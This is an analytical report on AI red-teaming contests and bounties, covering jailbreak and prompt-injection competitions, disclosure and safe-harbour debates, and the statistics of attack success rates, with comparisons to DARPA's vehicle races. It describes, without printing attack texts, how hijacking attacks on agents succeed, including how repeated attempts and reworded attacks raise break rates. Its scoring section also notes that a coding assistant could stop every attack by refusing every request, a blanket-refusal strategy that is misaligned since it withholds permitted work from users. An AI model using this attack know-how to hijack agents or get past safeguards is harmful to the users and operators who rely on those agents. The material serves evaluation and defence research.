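Hackers used to ordinary security bounties found this standard frustrating. During the first day, the panel began to pay $50 for an interesting single prompt and $500 for a systematic failure. Many single jailbreaks followed, and by evening the panel had stopped paying $50 for them. One security engineer, annoyed first by the rejections and then by the rule change, kept going and learned to show that a failure was systematic. He earned $2,350, almost a third of all the money paid. McGregor and colleagues think he would have given up without the early $50 payments.

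The panel's standard suits robustness failures, where users can tell from the rate what to expect, but it is less suited to security failures because an attacker needs only one dependable prompt. McGregor and colleagues accept that a single prompt resembles a security vulnerability but argue that such a prompt does not show that a probabilistic system has violated its documentation.

The system the hackers tested also differed somewhat from the one the panel had in mind. When OLMo's companion filter, WildGuard, detected a harmful request, the event's software asked OLMo again with an instruction to refuse, instead of blocking the answer. This made jailbreaks easier, and many reports reflected that set-up more than the model. In other cases, whether an answer was harmful depended on why the user wanted it or which country's law applied.

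OpenAI's public Safety Bug Bounty, launched in 2026, excludes jailbreaks and requires that a hijack of an agent work at least half the time, according to Help Net Security's *Make OpenAI’s models misbehave and earn a reward* (2026). This threshold keeps judges from spending time on flukes. But it also excludes an injection that works 30% of the time, which could hijack many agents if someone planted it on a busy web page.

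### Who receives the attacks

The two government institutes received all of the Arena's attacks. Each participating developer received the attacks on its own models and on open models, and the public received 95 attacks. CAISI, the American institute, says it will use the data to improve its security measurements and to advise on future contests. Gray Swan also published the test software without the attack texts, and it offers to run the full set of attacks on request.

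Giving each developer only the attacks on its own models protects its rivals but withholds useful information. Attacks that beat Claude Opus 4.5 often worked on other companies' models too, and OpenAI would not see them under this arrangement. A developer outside the partnership may see even less. Dziemian and colleagues do not name Google among the companies that helped design the contest, so it is unclear whether Google received the attacks that beat Gemini 2.5 Pro, the weakest model.

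People who find flaws outside contests face the same problem. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and consulted 49 experts in *FLARE-AI*. Organisations that receive reports rarely pass them on, so someone who finds a jailbreak that works on five companies' models has to report it five times, on forms that ask for different things. One form has seven fields and another 53. Only three of the 12 systems accept anonymous reports. The team built a form that can send one report to several developers and registries at once.

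### The arguments over publication

Some organisers publish nearly everything. The SaTML organisers released all the attack conversations and the defences they targeted, and Abdelnabi and colleagues had LLMail-Inject's entrants agree to publication when they signed up. The organisers of the spring 2025 agent contest, however, planned to keep their 4,700 selected attacks as a private test and update it with attacks from later contests, according to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*.

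Publishing findings lets outsiders check the judging, build defences and warn users. It also teaches new people to find flaws on behalf of defenders. Of the 24 bug hunters whom Akgul and colleagues interviewed, 18 said they learn from published reports. Google gives helping hunters learn as its reason for automatically publishing any report that is submitted from December 1, 2026, and earns $10,000 or more. It will publish these reports at least 30 days after the flaw is fixed.

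The objection to publishing these reports is that criminals read them too. Some of the hunters said they try published flaws on other companies' products, as a criminal would. The usual answer in software security is to delay publication until the flaw is repaired, as Google does. That works poorly for language models. If nobody knows how to repair a flaw, it would stay secret indefinitely, and an attack on one model often works on others whose makers have never heard of it.

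Advocates of openness can reply that secrecy has little benefit when so many attack techniques are already public. FAR.AI built universal jailbreaks of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro mostly from published techniques. But the same techniques failed against Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, so a new method that worked on those two would give attackers something they could not easily find elsewhere.

The case for publication is therefore strongest for low-stakes attacks, such as those that made LLMail-Inject's simulated assistant send an email, and weakest for universal jailbreaks on biological weapons. The AI evaluator Transluce makes a similar distinction in its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*. It tells the developer first about security vulnerabilities, including universal jailbreaks, and treats most other bad behaviour separately. An organiser could publish attacks that fall between these extremes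 after a fixed delay, whether or not a fix exists, and let outside researchers read any attacks it withholds under supervision.

### Fixes that trace back to a contest

Few published cases show a contest finding leading to a repair in an AI model. In the clearest case from the OLMo bounty, a policy researcher showed that OLMo readily gave legal advice, sometimes with invented content, and the panel changed the model card to say that the model was not meant for this. McGregor and colleagues think the change makes harm much less likely among responsible users. That seems optimistic, since many users never read a model card and the model itself behaved as before. McGregor and colleagues also expected later versions of OLMo and WildGuard to benefit from the reports.

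LLMail-Inject's organisers used attacks from the first phase to strengthen the defences for the second, but they did so on an imitation product. Of the Arena's replayed attacks, 16% succeeded against Google's newer Gemini 3 Pro, compared with 45% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Dziemian and colleagues do not attribute the lower rate to contest data, and the comparison is biased in the newer model's favour because the organisers had picked some of the attacks for having beaten the older one.

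Repairs to ordinary software are easier to trace, because a patch usually addresses a particular flaw. A developer who retrains a model changes many things at once and may not know which change stopped an attack. The developer could test whether the contest's attacks made the difference by training one copy of the model with them and another without them, then having new attackers try to break both. No developer seems to have published such a test.

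### Confidentiality agreements and legal risk

Confidentiality agreements also limit the public record. The agreement for OpenAI's biology bounty covers even communications between the company and the entrant. Anthropic's general disclosure policy is looser. According to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*, Anthropic supports researchers' right to publish but asks them to coordinate the timing.

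Bug hunters in the 2023 survey ranked limits on disclosure third from the bottom of 16 challenges, so they may give up the right to publish for little in return. Much of the harm from keeping findings secret falls on customers and other developers, who have no say in the agreement.

Contest rules give entrants permission to attack, but usually only on the organiser's platform. Testing whether a winning attack also works on the live product may mean breaking the developer's terms of service. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) found that the terms of leading AI companies prohibited much of this testing. They knew of researchers who had lost accounts at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney, and described colleagues who delayed work, showed results only to close contacts, or chose milder subjects to avoid trouble. This evidence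 comes from informal conversations among people who did the research anyway, so it cannot show how many others decided against doing such research.

The paper proposes that companies make two promises. A legal safe harbour would protect researchers from lawsuits if they test in good faith and follow disclosure rules. A technical safe harbour would protect their accounts and let them appeal mistaken suspensions. The paper argues that companies should not be the sole judges of good faith, as Meta and Anthropic then were under their own policies. OpenAI extended its existing safe harbour to academic research on model safety after reading a draft. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter in support, according to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025).

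The law has changed little since. In October 2024 the Librarian of Congress refused to exempt research on AI trustworthiness from the US ban on circumventing copyright protections. The Librarian reasoned that the researchers' difficulties came from the platforms' control over access rather than from the ban, so an exemption would not help (Federal Register, 2024). In *A Partial Victory for AI Researchers*, Cohen, the chief legal officer of HackerOne, interprets the ruling to mean that jailbreak prompts, prompt injection and opening a new account after a suspension do not violate the ban. These practices may still break a company's terms.

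HackerOne (2026) published a standard safe harbour for AI research in January. Companies that adopt it promise not to sue researchers over authorised work, to waive some of their terms of service, and to support researchers if third parties pursue them over that work. Adoption is voluntary, and the safe harbour covers only the adopter's own systems. Ten US state bills on advanced AI would regulate developers, but none includes a safe harbour for security research done with AI, according to *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026).

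Of the 24 interviewees, 16 called programmes without a safe harbour risky, and six would not consider one. The hunters still ranked legal threats second from the bottom among their challenges, probably because they already avoid the programmes where the threat is real. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) argues that evaluators who fear liability have reason to narrow their tests or soften their conclusions, and suggests writing a safe harbour into the evaluation agreement. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) points out that developers can make such commitments by contract without waiting for legislation. A contest organiser could likewise ask each sponsor to commit to letting entrants try their winning attacks on the live product, using test accounts and no real customer's data.

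## Early failure and later progress in repeated contests

The best vehicle in the 2004 desert race covered about 5% of its route. Nineteen months later, in the 2005 race, five vehicles completed a route nearly as long. A forecast based on the 2004 results would have been badly wrong. The first race measured how far one set of machines could get by a fixed date, and it was weak evidence of how hard the problem was because most teams had had little more than a year to build anything.

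The causes of an early failure are often a better guide to later progress than the score. Carnegie Mellon's engineers could explain nearly everything that went wrong with Sandstorm, and most of their explanations suggested a fix. It would have been a worse sign if the truck had gone further but left the road for no reason anyone could find.

In attack contests, the targets fail in early rounds, and progress means that attacks succeed less often. This progress is harder to measure because both the attackers and the targets change between rounds.

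### Four explanations for a better second round

Results can improve from one contest to the next because entrants learn, better entrants join, the test becomes easier, or entrants prepare only for that test. Usually more than one of these causes contributes.

An organiser can follow the same entrants from round to round to find out whether they learned. Sandstorm and TerraMax both failed in 2004 and completed the course in 2005, which is strong evidence of learning.

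The organiser can measure the effect of new entrants by leaving them out of the results and checking whether the improvement remains. Stanford's team, which won in 2005, and Gray Team, which came fourth, had not raced in 2004. Without them, the second race would still have had three finishers, all from returning teams. The number of applications had also nearly doubled. A larger field tends to produce a better best result even if the typical entrant is no better, but it cannot explain why the returning teams did so much better.

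The clearest way to check whether the test became easier is to run an unchanged old machine on the new course. Nobody seems to have done this with the desert vehicles, so the evidence comes from comparing the routes. The 2005 route had an easier start, but that explains only part of the improvement.

Only an unexpected test can show how far entrants have specialised in the test they prepared for. DARPA revealed the 2005 route two hours before the start, so no team could have tuned its vehicle to that road, but teams could still specialise in desert tracks with no traffic and a route supplied as a list of points. The Urban Challenge two years later came closest to an unexpected test. Carnegie Mellon and Stanford again took the top two places, but with different vehicles and a great deal of new software, so the teams' skill carried over much better than the machines' abilities.

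Most of the improvement in the desert races therefore seems to have come from learning, with some help from new entrants and an easier start. The Beijing half-marathon is less clear, because the 2026 teams had rehearsed on the course and some of what they learned may have been specific to it.

### Fifteen years from the desert to a paid ride

On October 8, 2020, Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in the Phoenix area. This was exactly 15 years after Stanley won in the desert and almost 13 years after six vehicles completed the Urban Challenge. Waymo had charged some passengers for rides since December 2018, but an employee was usually in the car to take over if necessary.

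DARPA's contests left out much of what a taxi has to deal with. The Urban Challenge had no pedestrians, cyclists or traffic lights. Professionals drove the other cars, on closed roads, and knew that robots were around them. DARPA also did not test whether a vehicle could work at night and in heavy rain, pick up strangers, or earn more than it cost to run.

The finals were also too short to show how rarely the vehicles failed. The vehicles that completed the 2005 and 2007 finals drove about 990 miles in total. Even if none had had a serious accident, the rule of three would show with 95% confidence only that such accidents happened less than about once every 330 miles. Human drivers in the United States typically go hundreds of thousands of miles between police-recorded crashes.

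The 2004 race made driverless vehicles look further away than they were. The 2005 race could easily have had the opposite effect, because finishing the course showed only that a machine could do it once, under the organiser's conditions. Most of the work over the next 15 years dealt with conditions that the organiser had excluded.

### Language models from 2024 to 2026

Fredrikson recalled that in Gray Swan's first contest, in September 2024, participants jailbroke the weakest chatbots in minutes and the strongest usually in about a day. These times give a rough starting point for language models, but they are one person's memory of a contest two years earlier and depend on how many people were trying. Fredrikson also told Kahn that developers have since made their models substantially more robust.

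In the spring 2025 agent competition, entrants broke all 22 models on every target behaviour, and *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* found that newer models were not reliably more robust than older ones. By the end of 2025, entrants in the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena could no longer break the best model in most scenarios. Gray Swan held further rounds of the Arena in the first quarter of 2026 and in April, June, July and August, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report*.

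Developers' system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models, show how uneven the later changes were. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes Anthropic's figures from a test of indirect prompt injection. They give the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once within a set number of attempts:

| Model | One attempt | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
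| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | – | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | – | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | – | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | – | 20.8% |

On Anthropic's test, Opus improved a good deal from one version to the next, while GPT-5.6 did about as well as GPT-5.5. OpenAI had trained GPT-5.6 against its automated attacker, GPT-Red, and every 2025 Arena attack that OpenAI then replayed against it failed. If the training had made the model harder to hijack in general, GPT-5.6 should have clearly outperformed GPT-5.5 on Anthropic's test too. This is only suggestive evidence that much of the gain was specific to the attacks OpenAI had used, because the two tests probably differ in their scenarios and settings.

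Reflection AI's tests of DeepSeek's models, by contrast, suggest progress. In its *Beam Model Technical Report*, a standard attack that has been public since 2024 succeeded 17.9% of the time against DeepSeek V4 Flash but in none of 949 trials against the newer V4.1 Flash. DeepSeek may well have trained the newer model on this well-known attack, but the gain was not confined to it. In another test, a simulated user worked towards a harmful goal over as many as 15 turns, adapting to the model's replies. V4 Flash went along with the user 52.7% of the time and V4.1 Flash 4.4%. However, resisting a malicious user is a different skill from ignoring instructions hidden in a document.

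The shrinking pool of capable attackers that Fredrikson describes makes open contests easier for models. This could explain why attacks succeed less often in those contests, but not why one model resisted the same fixed attacks better than another.

### Why yearly rates cannot simply be joined

Plotting published success rates by date can give a badly misleading trend, because contests use different denominators. The headline rates of the two 2025 contests, 12.7% of sessions in the spring and 3.2% of chats in the Arena, suggest a fourfold improvement. But only about 3.4% of attempts in the spring succeeded, and attempts are the denominator most like the Arena's, so the success rate seems to have hardly changed.

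The Decoder's *Every leading AI agent failed at least one security test* reports per-model rates of 1.5% to 6.7% for the spring competition. An average cannot be higher than every number that went into it, so the overall rate of 12.7% must have a different denominator.

Even with the same denominator, the mix of attacks can change the overall success rate. In the spring competition, 5.7% of direct attacks and 27.1% of indirect ones succeeded. The overall rate was 12.7%, so about a third of the sessions must have involved indirect attacks. If entrants had used them in 60% of sessions, the overall rate would have been about 18.5%, even though the models were no less robust. The Arena used only indirect attacks, which would have raised its rate, but it also required most of them to stay hidden from the user, which would have lowered it. The sizes of these two effects are unknown.

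In Gray Swan's newest contest, in November 2026, success rates per attempt ranged from 0.3% against GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, across 24 models, according to Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. In the 2025 Arena, they ranged from 0.5% to 8.5%. Robustness probably improved more over the year than a comparison of these ranges would suggest, given the gains on fixed tests. Gray Swan designs new scenarios and enters new models for each round, and attackers have had another year to learn.

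An organiser could make the rounds comparable by keeping one old model in every contest. Suppose attacks on the old model succeed 4% of the time in one year and 8% the next, when attacks on its successor succeed 4% of the time. The headline rate is 4% in both years, but the successor is about twice as hard to break as the old model when both face the same attackers in the same scenarios. The comparison is imperfect because people will have had longer to study the old model and may know attacks made especially for it. Keeping a few old scenarios as well would help show how much of the change came from the tasks.

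Fixed tests avoid some of these problems, but they become less useful as models improve. Anthropic ran the comparison that Schneier quotes on a newer test with 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks. According to TechFeed, this test replaced the one built from the spring 2025 attacks because Claude models had come close to a perfect score on it. Replacing a test for this reason is sensible, but the new scores can't be connected to the old ones unless someone runs several models on both tests.

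### A straight line of breaks

Within the Arena contest, the success rate of attacks on each of the 13 models stayed roughly constant. Dziemian and colleagues plotted the running total of successful attacks against the number of attempts, and the line for every model was roughly straight.

The straight lines could mean that entrants were neither learning to break a model nor using up a limited stock of flaws, or that the two effects roughly cancelled out. Learning would have bent the lines upwards as successes came faster, while running out of flaws would have flattened them, as usually happens in a bug bounty. The Arena also released its main scenarios in two waves, so entrants got fresh and perhaps easy targets partway through, just as they were becoming more skilled.

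How the organisers counted successes also helps to keep the lines straight. They removed an attack as a duplicate only if its text exactly matched an earlier attack on the same model in the same scenario, so an entrant could change a few words and count a second success. Nobody repaired the models during the contest, so a trick that worked on the first day would usually still work on the last. In a bug bounty, by contrast, the company pays once for each flaw and then fixes it, so finds become rarer.

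The Arena plot also shows attempts rather than time on its horizontal axis, so a drop in activity would not be visible. Entrants could have made half as many attempts in the last week, with half as many successes, and the line would still be just as straight.

The Arena ended before entrants had run out of successful attacks. Another 12,000 attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 would probably have produced about 60 more successes, though all of them could have come from the 13 scenarios that entrants had already broken.

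A plot of newly broken scenarios would be more useful and would almost certainly flatten. The chance that the next success will be in a new scenario, which indicates how much remains to be found, is roughly the number of scenarios with exactly one success divided by the total number of successes. If three of the 13 scenarios had been broken only once, for example, about one in 20 further successes would be in a new scenario. This assumes that people keep attacking in the same way, which a larger prize or a new technique could change.

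### What ten or 100 attempts add

The chance of success on one attempt is a poor guide to what a persistent attacker can do. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that a single strong attack got through the model's defences 4.7% of the time. The success rate rose to 33.6% with ten attempts and 63% with 100.

If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, at least one of ten attempts would succeed 1 − 0.953^10, or about 38%, of the time, and at least one of 100 would succeed 99% of the time. The reported rate for ten attempts is a little below this, but the rate for 100 is much lower, at about the level expected from 21 independent attempts.

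The most likely explanation is that the model was much easier to break in some scenarios than in others, as in the Arena. If it could not be broken in 37% of scenarios, and each attempt had a 7.5% chance of success in the other 63%, the share of scenarios broken after *k* attempts would be 0.63 × (1 − 0.925^*k*).

| Attempts | Reported | Same chance in every scenario | Breakable in only 63% of scenarios |
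|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% | 34% |
| 100 | 63.0% | 99% | 63% |

This model has two numbers fitted to the reported figures for one attempt and 100, so only the figure for ten tests it. The model fits that figure well but is surely too simple. The resistant scenarios might each have a one in 2,000 chance of breaking per attempt instead of zero. A hundred attempts would then break only about 5% of them, too few to notice here, but 1,000 would break 39%. Attempts that repeat the same few tricks could also flatten the curve.

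Repeated attacks are therefore less effective than they would be if attempts were independent, but they are still very effective. In this model's breakable scenarios, an attacker has an even chance of success after nine attempts, and real attackers would look for companies that use Opus 4.5 in ways similar to those scenarios.

Limiting the number of attempts helps most when the limit is strict. On the reported figures, allowing an attacker one attempt instead of ten would reduce the chance of a break by a factor of seven. In the model, allowing 50 attempts instead of 100 would reduce it by only about one percentage point, because nearly all the breakable scenarios would already have been broken. A strict limit may be hard to enforce against indirect attacks, since an attacker can send emails from many addresses or plant text on many pages.

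News reports disagree about which test produced these figures. The Decoder attributes them to a benchmark by Gray Swan, while VentureBeat's *Anthropic vs OpenAI red teaming methods reveal different security priorities* attributes them to adaptive attacks on the model as a coding agent. VentureBeat also reports that Opus 4.5 was a roughly sevenfold improvement in coding over Claude Sonnet 4.5, which it says attackers broke 70% of the time. A fall from 70% to 63% is far from a sevenfold improvement, so The Decoder is probably right. If so, the attacks were most likely a fixed collection, and people or programs that adapted their attacks to the model might well succeed more than 63% of the time.

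Later results show the same flattening, sometimes much more strongly. VentureBeat reported a test of Claude Opus 4.6 operating a computer through its screen, in which a single attack succeeded 17.8% of the time and at least one of 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time. If attempts had been independent, about eight would have been enough to reach that rate. With extra safeguards on, at least one of 200 attempts succeeded 57.1% of the time. The two 200-attempt rates match 11 and 8 broken scenarios out of 14, so the test may have been quite small. In a restricted coding environment, 200 attempts on the same model all failed. Any one of these results alone would give a buyer a very misleading idea of the model.

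The results for Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 were closer to the independent calculation, which predicts about 3% and 7% at 15 attempts, compared with the reported 2.0% and 5.5%. This fits the same explanation, because so few attacks succeeded that few of the breakable scenarios had been broken.

Automated attackers make it easy to run many attempts. Gray Swan's attacker, Shade, made up to 200 attempts per scenario on Reflection AI's Beam model. Reflection AI reports that in areas such as cyberattacks and prompt injection, individual attempts rarely succeeded, but Shade still broke most scenarios by trying repeatedly. It broke fewer than half of the scenarios on biological and chemical weapons. For prompt injection, Gray Swan had trained Shade against Claude models, so it may be better at breaking some developers' models than others.

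### The Frontier Hazard Tracker

The Frontier Hazard Tracker, which Gray Swan launched in December 2026, reports models' results on 17 safety tests. Its test of indirect prompt injection measures how often a model is compromised within 15 attacks, which are all different, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate at 2.3%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 2.5%, with Anthropic's models close behind, as iAfrica reports. Nemotron 3.5 Super VL had the highest at 94.3%.

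The gap between Nemotron and Argon depends on the number of attacks allowed. At 15 attacks, Nemotron's rate is 41 times Argon's. If attacks were independent, the rates for a single attack would be about 17% and 0.16%, a ratio of more than 100. After 1,000 attacks, they would be practically 100% and 79%. Argon's true rate after 1,000 attacks would probably be well below 79%, judging by how the curves for Claude flattened. Still, a low rate at 15 attacks is weak evidence of safety for a company whose attackers can make thousands of attempts.

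Attacks also succeeded most often against Nemotron in Gray Swan's live contest in November, so it was unusually easy to hijack in two quite different tests. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were generally more vulnerable than closed ones. One possible reason is that several developers of closed models sponsor Gray Swan's contests and receive the attacks that beat their own models. They can train on those attacks, which may make their models more robust in general or only against that style of attack. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they stay out of training data, but it draws on its contests for the attacks it tests with. Working with Gray Swan does not guarantee a good score, since Nvidia, which makes Nemotron, developed 12 new safety tests with the company.

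The tracker's results do not continue the series Anthropic published in July, although both give a rate within 15 attempts. Opus 5 scored 2.0% in July, which would have put it ahead of Argon's 2.3% in December. Either the tracker's ranking omits Opus 5 or the test has changed, and the current test is labeled version 2.0 in the tracker's list of updates. If Gray Swan runs new models on this version for several years, while people keep writing new attacks on the same models in live contests, readers will be able to see how much of any improvement carries over to attacks the developers have not seen.

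## How physical machines and language systems differ as contest targets

Gray Swan can run a fixed set of attacks on a new model as soon as a developer releases it, whereas DARPA took 19 months to hold its desert race again, and then used a different route. Much of this difference exists because vehicles are physical objects and language models are not. But DARPA also asked entrants to build a vehicle, while Gray Swan asks them to break a model, and it is easy to mistake the effects of this difference in task for the effects of hardware.

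### From the cost of a trial to the speed of repair

The 2005 desert race cost DARPA about $426,000 for each vehicle that started. The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena paid $40,000 in prizes for about 272,000 attempts, or 15 cents each. This excludes staff and computing, but even if the full cost was 100 times the prize money, each attempt would have cost only about $15. The organiser of a physical contest therefore has to ration trials and eliminate most entrants beforehand, while a language contest can let anyone try. DARPA also said that its land-use permit and the practicalities of the event limited the field to 25 vehicles, so more money alone would not have allowed a bigger race.

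Trials of language systems become expensive when people have to judge them. *Amazon Nova AI Challenge* (Sahai, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest in which university teams attacked and defended coding assistants. Three cybersecurity experts read each conversation in which software had found no insecure code. Partly because this review took time and money, Amazon limited each attacking team to 200 scored conversations with each defending team.

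An organiser can return a language model to the same starting text as often as it likes, so the Arena's organisers could replay old attacks on 15 models. The vehicles in DARPA's 2005 contest left the start at five-minute intervals and met different light and dust, and a vehicle that crashed needed repairs before it could try again. DARPA could not recreate the same conditions to find out whether a failure was bad luck. Language models don't always give the same answer to the same text, however, and Dziemian and colleagues consider it a weakness that they ran each attack only once. Organisers of language-model contests should run each winning attack several times.

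A truck stuck on an earth bank has clearly failed, though engineers may need its logs to learn why. A harmful answer from a language model can look like a good one, so the organiser has to define failure and find someone to apply the definition. Amazon's experts counted an attack as successful if the request was malicious and the assistant answered it with any code at all. They did not check whether each piece of code would do damage, because that was tedious and prone to error, so some of the attacks they counted must have produced harmless code.

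The danger to bystanders limits whom an organiser can let near the target. In the 2005 vehicle contest, a crew followed each vehicle with a radio switch that could stop it, and the staff included tow-truck operators and people to keep the route closed. Language contests can also expose people to harm. Amazon's earlier contests let users of its voice assistant Alexa talk to the entrants' programs. For its coding contest, Amazon replaced the users with attacking programs, because real users might have received unsafe answers. This protected the public but lost some variety, since Amazon had found real conversations a harder test than most fixed question sets.

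Simulation works better for language systems than for robots, because a made-up email reaches a model as text, just as a real one does, while a simulated floor lacks much of what makes a robot slip. Robot contests therefore need a final on real hardware. The AGIBOT World Challenge 2026 drew 526 teams from 27 countries, and its finalists had to perform tasks in Vienna with a real humanoid robot, AGIBOT's G2, according to eWeek's *AGIBOT World Challenge 2026 Tests Humanoid Robots in Real-World Settings*. A language contest can stay in simulation throughout, although the Arena's more authentic coding scenarios had a lower attack success rate than its artificial ones.

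A developer can change a language model's standing instructions in minutes and retrain it in weeks, so a contest can have many rounds. Amazon held three tournaments and a final in the first half of 2025. For 2026 it planned six rounds from March to August and a final in September, according to Penn State's *IST, engineering students competing in global Amazon Nova AI Challenge*. Frequent repairs also make results outdated sooner, because each result applies to a version that may be replaced within a month.

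Finally, every customer of a language model uses the same model, so one working jailbreak may affect all of them. This is why a developer may pay $25,000 for a single prompt. DARPA's vehicles were one-off machines, so a fault in Sandstorm's steering software affected only one team. This difference comes more from mass production than from hardware, since if a company sold 50,000 copies of Sandstorm, they would all have the same fault.

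### What 23 vehicles and 90,000 attempts can show

Five of the 23 vehicles in the 2005 final covered the whole route, which is 21.7%. To estimate how often similar vehicles would finish a similar route, a statistician might use the Wilson interval, which works reasonably well for small samples. With an observed share *p*, *n* trials and *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its two ends are

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*).

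For five out of 23, this gives a success rate of about 10% to 42%. Other robot contests have even fewer entrants. eWeek's *23 Humanoid Robot Teams Test Firefighting Skills* (2026) reports that three of 12 humanoid teams completed a firefighting task in Beijing in August 2026, which gives an interval of 9% to 53%.

In the Arena's tool-use scenarios, 4.82% of attempts succeeded, and Dziemian and colleagues give a 95% interval of 4.68% to 4.96%. An interval that narrow implies about 90,000 attempts. The interval for the desert race is more than 100 times as wide. Halving the width takes about four times as many trials, so DARPA would have needed about 90 vehicles.

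The Arena's interval is a precise estimate of the success rate under the contest's own conditions. If the same people made another 90,000 attempts of the same kind, on the same models in the same proportions, their success rate would probably be close to 4.82%. But that rate is an average across 13 models, and no company uses such a blend. In the same scenarios, attacks succeeded 0.6% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.9% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, both far outside the interval.

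The interval also doesn't measure how often attacks occur or how good they are. Suppose an office assistant reads 1,000 documents a day. If one document in 10,000 contains an attack and 4.82% of attacks work, someone will hijack the assistant about once every seven months. If one in 1,000 contains an attack, and attackers send only tested attacks that work half the time, someone will hijack it about every two days. A more precise estimate of the 4.82% would not help the company determine which case it is in.

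The interval is too narrow even as a statement about the contest. The calculation treats attempts as independent, but entrants reworded the same attack many times and some scenarios were much easier than others. The Arena had at most 18 tool-use scenarios. If their success rates had a standard deviation of five percentage points, which is a plausible guess, an estimate of the average for other scenarios of the same kind would have an interval of about 2.5% to 7.1%, some 16 times as wide as the published one. New scenarios would narrow that interval, but another 90,000 attempts on the same 18 would hardly change it.

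The vehicles were not independent either. They drove the same route on the same day, and two organisations each entered two vehicles. Both of the Red Team's finished, and both of Virginia Tech's stopped around mile 40. If each organisation counts once, four of 21 finished, and the interval is 8% to 40%. This is almost the same as before because an interval based on 23 trials is already wide, so the Arena's narrow interval is more likely to mislead a reader.

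### Hardware or contest type

The desert race was a build contest with physical machines, and the Arena was an attack contest with language systems. Comparing only those two cannot show which difference caused what. Other contests combine the features differently:

| | Build contest | Attack contest |
|---|---|---|
| Physical target | DARPA's races, AGIBOT World Challenge | Pwn2Own Automotive |
| Language target | Amazon Nova AI Challenge, for the defending teams | Indirect Prompt Injection Arena; Amazon Nova AI Challenge, for the attacking teams |

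Pwn2Own Automotive applies the rules of the Pwn2Own hacking contest to car equipment. Its targets in January 2026 included dashboard entertainment systems and electric car chargers. VicOne's *Pwn2Own Automotive 2026 Day 3* (2026) counts 73 attempts. *Pwn2Own Automotive 2026* (Childs, 2026) reports that entrants earned $1,047,000 for 76 previously unknown flaws in three days. That is about $13,800 per flaw, compared with less than $5 per successful attack in the Arena.

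These targets were physical, but the contest had few of the drawbacks of a desert race. Entrants could buy the same device, practise at home, and restart it when an attack failed. A stationary charger was also unlikely to injure anyone. Success was easy to see, as when one team got the video game Doom running on a charger.

Because each device is a mass-produced copy, separate teams often found the same flaws. In seven of the 13 results that Childs lists for the last day, at least one flaw was already known. A new flaw in one of the entertainment systems earned $5,000 and a known one $2,500. In these respects Pwn2Own Automotive is closer to an attack contest on software than to a race, even though its targets are physical devices. Hardware probably matters more after the contest, since updating thousands of installed chargers is slower than updating a model on the developer's own servers.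 The last day's results are also weak evidence about danger on the road, because an entertainment system does not steer or brake.

Attacks on machine vision depend more on physical conditions than attacks on language systems do. In Google Brain's 2017 contest, entrants altered image files, so each classifier received exactly the pixels they had chosen. A sticker on a road sign, however, would have to work at many distances, at many angles and in different light, and each test would require moving a camera past the sign. A mask meant to fool a face scanner presents the same difficulty. Public results from contests on real signs and faces seem scarce, perhaps for this reason.

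For the 2026 DEF CON hacking convention, the security company VicOne built a robot attack contest that runs in a simulator and includes altered visual inputs. Each team gets its own copy of the simulated environment, so nobody has to expose a live robot to unsafe conditions. Attempts are easy to run and repeat, as in a language contest. But the simulator can vary the light or the dirt on a lens only in ways its designers thought of, so an attack that works there may fail on a real camera, and one that fails there may work on a real camera.

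### A build contest for coding assistants

In the Amazon Nova AI Challenge of 2025, five university teams built language systems and five other teams built programs to attack them. Each defending team started from the same coding model and had to make it safer without making it less useful. Amazon had made this model for the contest so that attackers could not study a public one. In each tournament, every defending system faced 1,000 conversations of up to five prompts each. An attack succeeded if the system wrote insecure Python code or helped with a malicious request.

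Trials were cheap to run, but the systems used in them were expensive to build. Each team received a $250,000 grant, according to Czech Technical University's *Team AlquistCoder advances to the finals of Amazon Nova AI Challenge*. Grants for ten teams, divided by the 15,000 scored conversations in the three tournaments, come to about $167 per conversation before prizes. DARPA's cost per trial was also high partly because it was testing what people had built, although its teams paid for the building and DARPA paid for the test.

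A defender could have stopped every attack by refusing every request, so Amazon also measured the ratio of each assistant's usefulness to the original model's. It multiplied the share of attacks the assistant stopped by that ratio to the fourth power. In the first tournament, one team stopped 87% of attacks but kept only 75% of the original usefulness, so it scored 27. A team that stopped only 50% of attacks but lost no usefulness scored 50. A desert race doesn't need such a rule, because a vehicle can't win without moving.

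The published results from Sahai and colleagues give these averages and totals for the five defenders:

| Tournament | Attacks stopped | Score after the usefulness penalty | Conversations with malicious help | Conversations with insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68.8% | 48.1 | 587 | 967 |
| 2 | 67.3% | 59.9 | 237 | 1,378 |
| 3 | 73.2% | 69.4 | 178 | 1,039 |

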